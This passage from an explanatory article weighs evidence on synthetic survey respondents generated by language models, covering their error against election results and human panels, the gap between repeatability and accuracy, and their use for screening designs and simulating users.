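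Election results provide a way to check synthetic polls without relying on other polls. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the synthetic data had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties across 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Fourteen races are too few to be sure that the polls are better, but enough to rule out a large advantage for the simulation.

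Adding individual detail can even worsen the estimate for the whole population. The survey platform Prolific polled 996 Americans on politics and consumer subjects, then tried to reproduce the results with simulated respondents. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating each person from demographic facts tripled the error compared with asking the model for the overall distribution of answers. Demographic personas also did worse in Amazon's subscription tests, scoring 0.30 against 0.65 with no persona. Each simulated person probably adds the model's stereotype of their group, and these stereotypes accumulate in the total.

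Repeating a simulation does not reveal any of these errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarises a study by Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr that measured consistency and accuracy separately. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people recruited through Prolific and with 21 synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

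| How the model generated respondents | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| A whole batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| One after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample from them | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The best synthetic samples were as repeatable as the human ones, but agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions. Better generation methods improved repeatability a lot but agreement with people only a little. A market researcher who gets the same answer from two runs of the third method therefore can't treat that as confirmation, because both runs can share the same error. Multi-item scales were also much less stable than demographics and broad preferences, as were relationships between variables, which a company would use to segment its customers.

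Verasight and Prolific earn money from human respondents, while Shopify, Amazon and PyMC Labs stand to gain commercially if simulations work. The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the favourable ones mostly concern which option does better and the unfavourable ones mostly concern how many people hold a view.

### Screening, estimating and predicting a person

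The live tests support screening more than any other use of the agents. Suppose a shop has many new page designs, one in five of which is better than the current page, and its agents are right 77% of the time whether a design is better or worse. The agents will favour about 34% of the designs, and 46% of those will be real improvements, up from 20% before screening. The shop can skip two thirds of its live tests. But the agents will also reject 23% of the good designs, and more than half of the designs they favour will still be worse than the current page, so a live test of the favoured designs is essential.

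A simulation supports weaker conclusions when its results have not been compared with real outcomes. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve company projects with simulated users and presents the results as hypotheses to test later on people. In one project, about 98% of the simulated visitors to a professional networking site reached the sign-up page, but only about 1% said they would register. The simulated visitors gave identity checks and document storage as their concerns. It is reasonable to start by asking real visitors about these concerns, but the 1% figure is weak evidence of how many would register.

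Another project compared two revisions of a contract letter to clients, one changing the liability terms and the other changing both liability and payment terms. With personas, the simulated clients accepted the second version 17 percentage points more often. Without personas, they preferred the first by 15.5 points. Zhu and colleagues note that the prompts also differed in other ways, so the reversal may not come from the personas alone. With personas, three current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the second version. This agreement is some evidence for the result, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so they may share a mistake, as the twins of a single model do.

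Estimating a population's answers requires getting their levels right as well as their order, so it needs human answers to the same or very similar questions. Without these, a simulated poll is one model's forecast, and the usual margin of error doesn't apply. That margin is about 1.4 points either way for 5,000 real people, but the 5,000 simulated people in THESEUS missed by 6.7 points on average. Morris and colleagues therefore describe synthetic samples as predictions, not measurements.

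Neither kind of success carries over to individuals. SimGym's agents could match every shop's real result even if none of them bought what any particular customer would have bought. The twins in the Rufus study gave ratings similar to people's but almost never chose the same product. Shopify tested the simulation for deciding which theme to launch, but none of these group tests measured whether the same agents could help a retailer decide which customers should see a higher price.
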